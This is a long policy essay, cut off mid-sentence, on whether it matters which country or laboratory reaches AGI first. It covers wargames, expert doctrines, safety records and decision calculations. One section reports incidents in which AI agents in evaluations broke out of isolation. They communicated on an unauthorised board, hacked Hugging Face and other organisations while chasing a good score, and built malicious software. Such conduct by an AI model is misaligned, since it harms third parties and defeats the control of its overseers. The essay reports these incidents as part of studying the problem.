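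A foreign state's investment in an AI company does not guarantee its citizens access to the company's models. Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds had both invested in Anthropic by 2025. When the US government required licences in June 2026 for any foreigner to use the company's best models, Singaporeans and Qataris needed them too.

Shareholders' rights also depend on the host's courts. *Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog post on the value of an American lead, points out that Chinese rules mostly keep foreigners from acquiring voting power in companies, and that the outcome of a Chinese lawsuit may depend on personal connections. It trusts American courts more. But if the first project could disarm every other military power, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers plausible, no court could force it to share. The project might still choose to give power back, but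 foreign investors would have to rely on that choice.

Bostrom says any technologically capable country could be the host, so the company could in principle be Swiss. Foreign investors would have less reason to fear that Switzerland would use the system to dominate them, but more reason to fear that someone else would seize it. Spreading the data centres among several members would reduce both risks, although each member would have to trust the others to guard a copy of the weights.

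## How do players in exercises react to who is ahead?

Analysts can work out what the US government would have reason to do if a laboratory in Hangzhou or Zurich reached AGI first, but officials in a real crisis would have little time and might miss much of it. In a policy exercise, also called a tabletop exercise or a game, people with relevant experience play those officials and recommend a response to an invented crisis. RAND runs a large series of these exercises called Day After AGI.

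### What an exercise can show

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises. For each one, RAND picks 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge. They spend two hours playing the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on security, and don't have to prepare. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor presents the crisis in two turns while notetakers record the discussion. The researchers then compare several runs, looking for the judgements players struggled with and the capabilities and plans they wished they had.

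After the first report on the series came out, Girven, a member of the RAND team, wrote that the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The web page of the RAND group in charge, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, now reports hundreds of sessions, some of them for international partners.

The exercises would be a poor basis for prediction. Players know that nobody will die if they order an attack, and the facilitator tells them things that real officials would have to find out. Each scenario is also run only a few times. Even if 30% of groups would order an attack in a given crisis, there is a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that none of six groups would.

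Exercises are better at exposing gaps in preparation. If several groups of experienced people cannot say who in the government would check a company's claim to have built AGI, the government probably has no good procedure for checking it. That conclusion holds even if the crisis in the scenario never happens.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is about a race between China and the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

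Players had to judge whether to believe these claims. Beijing's deadline might be only an ambition, and the American company had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted government help. Players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would speed up the American company even if the Chinese programme failed, so they are a sensible response to a Chinese lead only if the United States' problem is a lack of speed.

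Players debated how exactly it would endanger American security if China reached AGI before an American company did, rather than assuming it would be a disaster. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage. Their advice depended heavily on what they believed about that advantage and about safety.

| What players believed | What they tended to recommend |
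|---|---|
| AGI gives its first owner an advantage | A more aggressive response, too fast for the government's usual procedures |
| Falling behind China is a greater danger than AI's threat to humanity | Countering China's progress or accelerating America's |
| The safety risks are serious | Giving up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it |

Belief in a first-mover advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that could help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. A player who expects the follower to catch up soon has little reason to risk a war over who comes first.

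The pattern doesn't prove that these beliefs caused the advice. Someone who has favoured a hard line on China for years may find a first-mover advantage plausible because it supports that line. A player can also have reason both to hurry and to negotiate, if they think that AGI brings a lasting advantage but that its developer may lose control of it.

How much time players thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. The government might have months to decide how to respond to a system that matches human experts, but waiting a few weeks could be too long if the system will soon make itself far more capable. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted to act faster than normal procedures allow, but the government would also need those procedures to discover that the company's claim was false. An official who was wrong about the advantage would therefore be less likely to find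 out in time.

The two turns differ in too many ways to show how players react to a Chinese leader compared with an American one. The first involves a Chinese state programme with a deadline, and the second a private American company with a result. Every group also heard about China first, so players had already spent part of the session worrying about Beijing when the company asked for help. They might have been less generous to the company if its request had come first.

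### The same attack with different suspects

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario gives some evidence of how much an actor's identity matters to players. In its first turn, the United States suffers a massive cyberattack and cannot tell who is responsible. Over four runs, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. About a week later in the story, players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled.

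Since every group read about the same attack, the damage alone cannot explain why players disagreed. But the players chose their own suspects, so those who blamed China may already have wanted to confront it. The scenario is also about who attacked, whereas a state that is merely ahead in AI has not yet done anything to its rivals.

Other recommendations did not depend on who the culprit was. Players wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, which they thought might require help from AI companies. A government could begin this work before it knew who would be first to build AGI.

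### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, an older game, the players determine who leads. Teams play governments such as the United States and China, or companies such as Google and Baidu, and compete for researchers, computing power and data. By 2024 its facilitators had run it 43 times over four years. The designers wanted both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Because of the second aim, players may face more danger than they would in a neutral game.

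According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers observed that technology companies generally ended up in a race, and emphasised safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time.

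In the exercises, disruptions to the chip supply repeatedly slowed AI development without stopping it, and made relations between the teams less stable. American companies and the American government often disagreed about autonomous weapons, then reached agreements over policy or resources. A planner who treats the United States as a single actor would miss those negotiations.

The attacks by trailing governments are a warning, but they don't show how likely a real government is to attack, because a player who starts a war in a game doesn't suffer the consequences. The comparison between leading and trailing teams is also unfair, because a team that takes more risks may be more likely to get ahead, and might have been just as aggressive had it fallen behind. Facilitators would have to assign the lead at random to separate the effects of a team's temperament from those of its position.

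The games were also played before 2025, when players had to imagine AI agents breaking into a company on their own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models in a cyber evaluation had done this to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. People who have read about that incident may worry more about loss of control and less about who is ahead than the earlier players did.

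### Who sits at the table

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of Congress played the American side and an AI agent played Beijing. The members came from the House committees on homeland security and on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. They know the subject well, but those on the China committee may be more likely than other politicians to see a Chinese lead as a threat.

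Unlike a human opponent, an AI agent can play Beijing hundreds of times from the same instructions, which would be useful for testing how American players respond to a consistent adversary. But the agent's portrayal of Chinese policy comes from its training texts and instructions. If these present Beijing as bent on dominance, the American players will face an opponent that confirms their fears.

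*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of their country's cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer had the government's funding and public support, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

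The scenario shows a difficulty with being on the same side as the developer, although it is not a race between states. To act against FlowGPT, ministers had to admit that they had backed a dangerous product and accept damage to a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. An adversary's model would have posed the same technical problem, but acting against it would not have embarrassed them. A government might therefore be slower to restrain its own country's leading developer than to act against a foreign one.

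Once the open-weight model appeared, ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer was of little use. Ministers also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. Sharing it broadly makes more sense if criminals threaten everyone than if the main concern is which state is ahead. RAND could test this by adding a third turn in which officials learn that the open-weight model came from China, or from the United States.

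Canada has also hosted an exercise, a full day of discussion in the spring of 2025 that Cass-Beggs and da Mota's think tank organised with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Canadian prime minister. Cass-Beggs and da Mota based their scenarios partly on this discussion. Their scenarios do not vary the AI leader's nationality, so the exercise gives little evidence about how Canadians would react to an American lead compared with a Chinese one.

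### A test with swapped leaders

None of these exercises changed the leader while keeping the rest of the crisis the same, so they can't show how much of the players' reaction was due to the leader's identity. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to matched scenarios. Every group would read about a private laboratory with the cheap training method and a seven-month lead, but the laboratory would be in Hangzhou for some groups and in San Francisco, Paris or Zurich for others. The quality of the intelligence, the developer's public statements and the list of possible responses would stay the same.

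Before learning where the laboratory was, each player would privately estimate the chance that the first developer gains a lasting advantage and the chance that it loses control. Afterwards, players would write down their own advice before any discussion, because one forceful speaker can sway a whole group. Suppose observers then score the advice from 0 for waiting to 10 for an attack, and the average scores for American players look like this:

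| | Hangzhou leads | Paris leads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who expect a lasting advantage | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Players who expect others to catch up soon | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, the leader's identity would matter four times as much to players who expected a lasting advantage as to players who did not. American officials who disagreed about how to treat a Chinese lead would do better to debate how long it would last than what China intended. If the difference were 4 in both rows, China's intentions would be more useful to debate.

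The experiment would need many more than six runs. Suppose the average scores of groups with the same briefing have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two leaders at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 16 groups for each leader:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 ÷ 2)² ≈ 16

That makes 32 groups to compare two leaders and 64 to compare four. With only six runs, three for each of two leaders, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about five points or more. Sixty-four sessions would be a large project, but RAND has already run hundreds.

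Researchers could save sessions by having each group play twice, with a different leader each time. Half the groups would start with Hangzhou and half with San Francisco, to cancel out the effect of order. But players would notice what had changed. Someone who would otherwise recommend sabotage against only the Chinese laboratory might recommend it against both laboratories, or neither, to look consistent.

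Players might also dispute the premise. American officials may find a seven-month Chinese lead so unlikely that they spend the first hour questioning the intelligence, which many would not do if the lead were American. Their doubts would themselves be a finding, because a government that was slow to believe an adversary was ahead would lose some of its time to respond. But researchers would need to record these doubts separately, or they might mistake disbelief for restraint.

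Researchers could add such a comparison to future exercises, and more will probably be held. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers continue to wargame scenarios, and CNAS (2026) wants an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. A second version of that exercise, with players as Chinese leaders watching an American company approach AGI, would need little more than a new briefing and another session.

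Americans playing Chinese leaders would still be guessing how those leaders think, so the best test would use players from both countries. If Americans facing a Chinese lead and Chinese players facing a US lead gave similar advice, being behind an adversary would be enough to explain that advice. If their advice differed, researchers would have to look at what each country could do about its position and how its officials see the other country. Serving officials might be reluctant to take part, or to speak freely if they did. The CNAS study's discussion of strikes provoked an angry editorial in the Global Times, and a record of real officials choosing a strike in an exercise could cause much more trouble.

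## Which matters more, the leader's values or its control of the system?

American officials may react more strongly to a laboratory in Hangzhou than to one in Paris because they expect China to do worse things with AGI. They are assuming that the AI will do what the laboratory or its government wants. If nobody can control the system, the developer's intentions hardly affect what happens, and the danger is the same whether the laboratory is in Hangzhou, San Francisco or Paris. Many arguments about who should lead in AI therefore depend partly on whether anyone could control it.

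### Three positions

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner think the leader's political system largely determines the outcome. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove that limit. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition in Xinjiang, and China exports such technology to other authoritarian governments. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns of a permanent dictatorship and adds that AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty. He says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might leave other countries alone, but he considers its record too bad to take the chance.

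Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence. In their 2025 book, they argue that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI, which would threaten humanity's survival (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*). MIRI (2026) applies this argument to "anyone, anywhere" who uses present methods. A developer who understood its AI far better might be an exception, but no country has that understanding today. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss how the United States, China and other countries could work together to stop superintelligence.

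Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He criticises the "entente" strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, it relies on a coalition of democracies that builds a lead in AI and offers to share the benefits. Tegmark expects China to respond by racing too, and both sides to cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would be no better off than the loser. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it, and then both sides lose.

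Tegmark challenges companies that claim to have a plan for controlling AGI to publish it. He argues that a company with a working plan would gain by sharing it, because if a rival won the race, the company would still want that rival to control its AGI. This is a good reason to be suspicious of secret plans, although a company might keep a working plan secret if the same research made its models more capable.

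Tegmark wants governments to encourage "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. AGI developers would have to show quantitatively that their systems were safe enough, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest. His prediction depends on both governments sharing his view of the danger, because a government that expected to control its AGI would see the standards as a way to lose the race.

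Others think the leader's values and its control of the system both matter, but the United States and China differ less, or less certainly, than American strategists assume. An online discussion from 2025, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, compares AGI under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) with AGI under the US government (USG). The person who started it is neither American nor Chinese, and accepts for the sake of argument that AGI will serve a great power's interests. They then ask what life would be like for a non-citizen under each, which Brazil's planners would also have to ask.

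### Dominance, extinction or replacement

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools. The last column of this table shows what each would imply about the leader.

| Doctrine | What advanced AI does | Can people control it? | Importance of the leader's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lets the first developer overpower every other state | Yes | Very high |
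| Extinction | Becomes at least as powerful | Probably not | Very low |
| Replacement | Does much of today's human work, but leaves states and economies in place | Mostly yes | Similar to that of any leading economic power |

The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. They disagree mainly about control, so someone could move from Aschenbrenner's position to Yudkowsky's by changing one belief. Experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. Amadori and colleagues list Yudkowsky at over 95% for human extinction after a loss of control, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Yann LeCun at 0%. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is for a civilisation-scale catastrophe and includes deliberate misuse.

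A person with an estimate like Amodei's has reason to worry both about who leads and about whether the leader can control the system, so they don't fit neatly into one school. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge, and they quote Amodei in support of both dominance and replacement. Anthropic's paper on 2028 is also hard to place. It treats a Chinese lead as one of the greatest threats to a good outcome, but rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

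Miotti, who co-wrote the classification, founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI and argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). The classification is useful despite this advocacy because it separates a disagreement about engineering from one about politics.

### Would a Chinese-led future be worse?

Suppose now that the developer can control its AGI. People who compare a future led by the Chinese Communist Party with one led by the United States often mix up four questions: who would suffer in the next few years, whose values would last, whether anyone could correct the leader's mistakes, and how likely war would be.

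China's repression of its own citizens is the clearest argument for an American lead, since AGI would make such repression cheaper. Aschenbrenner cites mass surveillance, the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms. A contributor to the forum discussion sees serious flaws in both countries but considers the police state in Xinjiang worse than anything the United States has done to its own citizens.

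The comparison is less clear for wealth. Another contributor expects China to share the gains from AGI more equally, because American productivity has risen for about 50 years while workers' wages have stagnated. The reply is that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that in downturns his government has preferred investing in industry to helping households spend more. Neither country has ever had to decide how to support people whose work nobody needs, so past policy is weak evidence of what either would do.

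Defenders of an American lead argue that, in the long term, moral progress needs open disagreement. People had to be free to challenge accepted views before societies gave more weight to the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals. If the Chinese Communist Party had AGI, it might relax some of its repression because protests no longer threatened it, and its subjects might live fairly well. But the society could still miss much better futures that people would have found through free debate. The objection is to the party's rule rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

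Critics reply that the argument treats the party's present beliefs as permanent, although China's leaders turned from Maoism to markets within a few years of Mao's death. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would prevent any such change in future. If he is right, China's history of changing course is little reason to expect it to do so again. But if AGI leaves rulers exposed to economic failure, rivals within the party and public anger, the party's present values are a poor guide to its values in 50 years.

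The United States has more ways to correct mistakes, including elections, courts, a free press and independent organisations. It could change direction several times while AGI was still spreading. These advantages are greatest if AGI transforms society over ten or twenty years, and smallest if a president could use it within months to escape the limits on presidential power. An American lead is therefore safest if the transformation is slow, which is also when being first brings less power.

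Correction also depends on openness. One argument in the forum discussion is that the world would be less likely to learn of a dangerous accident in a Chinese laboratory, and it cites as a precedent that China suppressed information about the origins of COVID. Leading laboratories everywhere publish little of their research, as one reply points out, but American employees have more freedom to resign and warn the public. A Chinese employee could report a problem to the party, but this would help only if officials wanted to hear about it and understood it.

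The United States has used force far from its borders much more often than China has in recent decades. But China may have held back only because it had less power to do so, and a state with AGI would face fewer external limits. China also claims Taiwan and has a disputed border with India, so planners in Taipei or New Delhi would have particular reason to fear a Chinese lead. Planners in Tehran, whose country the United States bombed in 2025 and 2026, would worry more about an American one.

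Policymakers rarely face a choice between AGI only in the United States and AGI only in China. One contributor thinks the choice is more often between China matching an American AGI after 6 to 12 months and matching it after 3 to 6 months. Tighter export controls might produce the longer delay. Predictions that the Chinese Communist Party would rule for centuries are relevant to that choice only if the extra months would prevent the party from ever gaining the power to do so.

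### How ethics changes the answer

Two planners could agree on all these facts and still rank the futures differently.

| What the planner values most | What the comparison depends on | Which lead it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights for their own sake | Censorship, detention, surveillance, conduct in war | American for people under the leader's rule, less clear for foreigners |
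| The welfare of people alive today | Distribution of wealth, risk of war | Neither clearly |
| The welfare of everyone who will ever live | Lasting values, chance of correction | American, provided the United States stays an open society |
| Humanity's survival | Control of the system, risk of war | Whichever developer is more careful |
| The planner's own country | Its relations with each power | Depends on the country |

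Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare, sometimes conclude that present persecution counts for little if trillions of people may live in the future. Someone who thinks governments must never violate certain rights would reject that trade-off. Both might prefer an American lead, but new evidence would affect them differently. If China closed its detention camps, for example, the defender of rights would have a strong reason to reconsider, while the utilitarian would mainly ask whether this made the Communist Party more open to correction.

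Survival matters on every view in the table, because an AI that killed everyone would end rights and welfare too. Someone who thinks control is unlikely therefore doesn't need to settle the other questions first. But for people who expect developers to keep control, the answer can depend on their ethical view.

### Does nationality predict safety practice?

Anthropic claims that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. It reports that as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI found that when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

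DeepSeek has since replaced that model, so newer results are a better guide. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than leading American models. The gap in refusals therefore lasted into 2026 for at least one important Chinese company.

Other tests don't favour American models. In one comparison of open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5, a Chinese model, had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%. The only American models included, two from OpenAI, had rates of 47% and 59%. These were not OpenAI's strongest models, so the result is weak evidence about a race between the best systems. But it is evidence against the idea that training a model to follow Chinese censorship rules necessarily makes it more deceptive.

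Refusal tests measure whether a model helps users who want to do harm, not whether it deceives people. A model could refuse every harmful request and still resist its developer, or obey its developer completely and help anyone build a weapon. When the weights are open, users can remove the safeguards from a Chinese or an American model, so the decision to publish the weights may affect misuse more than the developer's nationality does.

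The United States has a larger community working on the dangers of superintelligence than China does. Contributors to the forum discussion ask where to find Chinese counterparts to METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, or to the researchers who have resigned from OpenAI in protest. Another contributor points to a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which documents a Chinese debate about AI safety that sometimes extends to human extinction. A MIRI memo updated in October 2026 finds that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage in global AI governance. A government gives up little by making such statements, and they don't show what its laboratories do.

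The party also has a selfish reason to control AI. It tolerates no rival centre of power, and a system that escaped its developer might become one. This could make Beijing quicker than Washington to shut down a dangerous project. But officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl. Nobody has seen either government decide whether to stop its leading laboratory from finishing an AGI.

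### The attack on Hugging Face

Several American AI systems escaped their developers' limits in 2026. In the most serious known case, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

An independent METR investigation published in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at working out how the evaluation's scoring system worked. OpenAI had given them a task, and they pursued a good score in a way nobody at the company intended.

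Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In May, when some of these tests were under way or already over, Anthropic published its argument that democracies should lead because they can develop AI more responsibly.

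In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. People eventually stopped the agents or contained the damage in all these incidents, so the incidents were failures of control but not the permanent loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

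The reported incidents don't show that American laboratories have less control of their agents than Chinese ones. American companies have the most capable agents, test them heavily and disclose at least some of what goes wrong. A lack of similar reports from China could mean that Chinese laboratories are more careful, that their agents are too weak to break into a company, or that nobody has reported the incidents. Researchers can't compare incident rates without knowing how many tests each laboratory ran.

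The refusal tests and the incidents therefore can't settle which country would control AGI better, because the tests cover misuse more than control and the incidents have no Chinese comparison group. Researchers could learn more by giving American and Chinese agents of similar ability the same tasks in the same isolated network, then counting how often each tried to leave it. That would compare the models, but to compare the laboratories, outside inspectors would also have to see how each company monitors its agents and how quickly it shuts them down.

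For now, a planner can say that American laboratories publish more about safety and that their best models have refused dangerous requests more reliably, but can't assume that an American AGI would be under control. It would be better to ask whether a particular developer admits outside evaluators, protects its weights and has ever delayed a valuable model, since American companies differ on these points too.

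### How racing affects control

Control also depends on how much time the leader has. Anthropic argues that if Chinese and American laboratories are close together, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-month and a two-year lead could decide whether superintelligence goes wrong. Tegmark agrees that racing makes AI less safe, but he thinks an American attempt to build a long lead would start the race that Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want to avoid.

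Because the United States is ahead today, a Chinese lead would probably be small, at least at first, and both countries would be racing hard. That scenario might end in loss of control even if the Chinese developer were as careful as an American one would have been. To isolate the effect of nationality, the planner would have to compare a narrow Chinese lead with an equally narrow American one.

A leader can use some of its lead for safety. OpenAI's two-week pause would have used up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead if it delayed the American frontier by two weeks while Chinese laboratories kept working at full speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race too little to matter, and that the effect could help or hurt the United States. This argument is more plausible for ordinary testing than for a six-month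 halt.

Suppose an American developer with a seven-month lead has a 60% chance of controlling its AGI if it races to the end, and 90% if it first spends six months on safety. During those six months, a Chinese developer might overtake it. That developer would be racing too, and would have a 50% chance of control. If *q* is the chance that China overtakes, the pause makes control more likely as long as

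0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q > 0.6

which is true if *q* is below 75%. Someone who cared only about control would therefore accept a large risk of a Chinese lead in exchange for the six months, even though these invented figures make the Chinese developer less safe. Someone who also feared what the party would do with an AGI it controlled would accept less risk.

The result depends heavily on how much six months of work would achieve. If it raised the American developer's chance of control from 60% to just 62%, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken was below about 17% (0.02 ÷ 0.12). Yudkowsky and Soares would put all the chances of control close to zero with present methods. On their view, a six-month American pause would achieve very little, and the two countries would have to stop together.

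## How can the cases be compared in numbers?

The six-month pause calculation counted only the chance that the leader keeps control of its AI, so it treated an American success and a Chinese one as equally good. A planner who also cares who leads has to assign a value to a future in which an adversary leads and keeps control. People will dispute any such value, but stating it lets them see how much a recommendation depends on it.

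### A formula with three inputs

Let *p* be the chance that the planner's own side is first, and *c* the chance that the leader keeps control of its system, whoever the leader is. Let *v* be the value of a future in which an adversary leads and keeps control, on a scale where the same future under one's own side is worth 1 and loss of control is worth 0. The expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

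value = c × [p + (1 − p) × v]

The expected value is *c* if the planner's own side is first and *c* × *v* if the adversary is. The leader's identity is worth the difference, *c* × (1 − *v*). Someone who gives control a 5% chance (*c* = 0.05) and thinks an adversary's future worthless (*v* = 0) would value the leader's identity at only 0.05, while someone who puts *c* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.2 would value it at 0.72.

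Suppose the American government can race or hold back. In this invented example, if it races, it has an 80% chance of being first, but the leader has only a 60% chance of control. If it holds back, its chance of being first falls to 50%, and the leader's chance of control rises to 80%.

- Racing: 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.48 + 0.12v
- Holding back: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.40 + 0.40v

Holding back is better if *v* exceeds about 0.29 (0.08 ÷ 0.28). Two officials who accept the same odds could still disagree about racing if one values a Chinese-led future at 0.1 and the other at 0.5.

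The break-even point moves a long way if the planner changes just one input, the chance of control when the United States holds back.

| Chance of control if the US holds back | Holding back is better if *v* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (no safer than racing) | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

Holding back might also shrink the lead less than the example assumes. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would cut a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If rules like these lowered *p* only from 0.80 to 0.79, raising *c* from 0.60 to 0.61 would be enough to justify them, even at *v* = 0. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that regulation tends to expand, as financial rules did after 2008 and aviation rules did after 11 September 2001.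 If *p* eventually fell to 0.70, *c* would have to rise to about 0.69 to compensate.

A planner may want to drop two simplifications. The formula gives every leader the same chance of control, although the American and Chinese chances could differ. The examples also assume *v* is at least 0, but someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction would give it a negative value. At *v* = −0.5, racing scores 0.42 and holding back scores 0.20.

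### Racing China or leaving the field to it

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024), presents a more detailed calculation of this kind. It compares three American policies: racing China to transformative AI, leaving China to build it alone, and trying to persuade China to join a multinational consortium that would develop it slowly. Niplav assigns extinction a value of 0 and success by the consortium a value of 1.

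The calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation. The author gives each input a range instead of a single number, and a computer draws from the ranges 100,000 times and averages the results. The ranges have these averages:

| Who develops transformative AI | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
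| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 |
| The consortium | 2% | 1 |

Racing scored 0.754 and leaving the field to China 0.722, which surprised the author. Trying for a consortium scored 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. The author therefore recommends trying if the chance is at least 20%, although by these figures trying beats racing once the chance exceeds about 12.5%.

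The averages in the table are enough to reproduce the main result. An American win is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and a Chinese win after a race is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For racing to average 0.754, the United States must win about 53% of the races. That is low for a country with the one-year lead the author assumes. The simulation drew the American and Chinese dates separately, from ranges that span decades, so a one-year head start had little effect on who won.

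A commenter suggested deriving the Chinese date from the American one by adding a delay that averages one year, with a standard deviation of one year. niplav later linked the two dates and reported no perceptible change. This is puzzling, because with the commenter's figures the United States would win about 84% of the races and racing would score about 0.82.

Other commenters criticised the comparison itself. The simulation assumes that China will certainly be first if the United States doesn't race, but a slower American programme might still win, and China might slow down too. If the United States still came first about a quarter of the time without racing, and those wins were worth as much as a win after a race, not racing would score as well as racing. Another objection is that an unhurried Chinese developer might be safer than an American one in a race. Letting China go first scores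 higher than racing if it carries less than about an 11% chance of catastrophe, instead of 15%.

Supporters of a pause said that hardly any of them want the United States to stop alone. They want China to stop too, and one argued that the United States could keep racing until China signed an agreement. An unconditional US promise not to race might even remove China's reason to negotiate.

One reader thought so many arbitrary inputs gave false precision, and that ranking the futures would work as well. niplav correctly answered that a decision needs probabilities as well as preferences. niplav chose the post's probabilities to represent a typical reader, though, and later gave a personal estimate of about 60% for catastrophe, mostly in futures with a race, and 45% without one. If the 60% applies whoever wins, racing scores about 0.35 and leaving the field to China about 0.47.

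The simulation's result also depends on the value assigned to a Chinese-led future. After a race, the table values that future at 0.84 of the American-led one (0.80 ÷ 0.95), far more than Aschenbrenner or Anthropic would accept. If the values of both Chinese-led futures are halved, racing scores 0.60 and leaving the field to China scores 0.36. Readers can therefore get either answer from the same model using inputs that serious people accept, so its main result should not persuade anyone who doesn't already share its inputs.

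### Choosing by regret

Planners who can't agree on probabilities can compare policies by regret, which is how much less a policy yields in a given future than the best policy for that future. Analysts using robust decision making often calculate regret across thousands of futures, but three are enough to show the principle.

Suppose Germany has three options. It can race, by putting its money into an American-led project and relying on the resulting systems. It can hedge, by keeping essential services on models it runs itself and strengthening its defences against attack. Or it can seek an accord, by making an international agreement on AI its priority. These are invented payoffs out of 10, with the regret in brackets:

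| | Ally first | Neutral first | Adversary first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9 (0) | 3 (4) | 2 (3) | 4 |
| Hedge | 7 (2) | 6 (1) | 5 (0) | 2 |
| Seek an accord | 6 (3) | 7 (0) | 1 (4) | 4 |

Racing scores highest if an ally is first, because Germany then has a share in the winning project. An accord scores highest under a neutral leader, which has its own reasons to want both great powers in an agreement. It scores lowest under an adversary that ignores it. Hedging is the best choice only if an adversary is first, but it always scores close to the best option, so it has the smallest maximum regret.

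Expected value can give a different answer. Compared with hedging, racing gains 2 points if an ally is first and loses 3 in both other cases. If *a* is the chance that an ally is first, racing is better on average when

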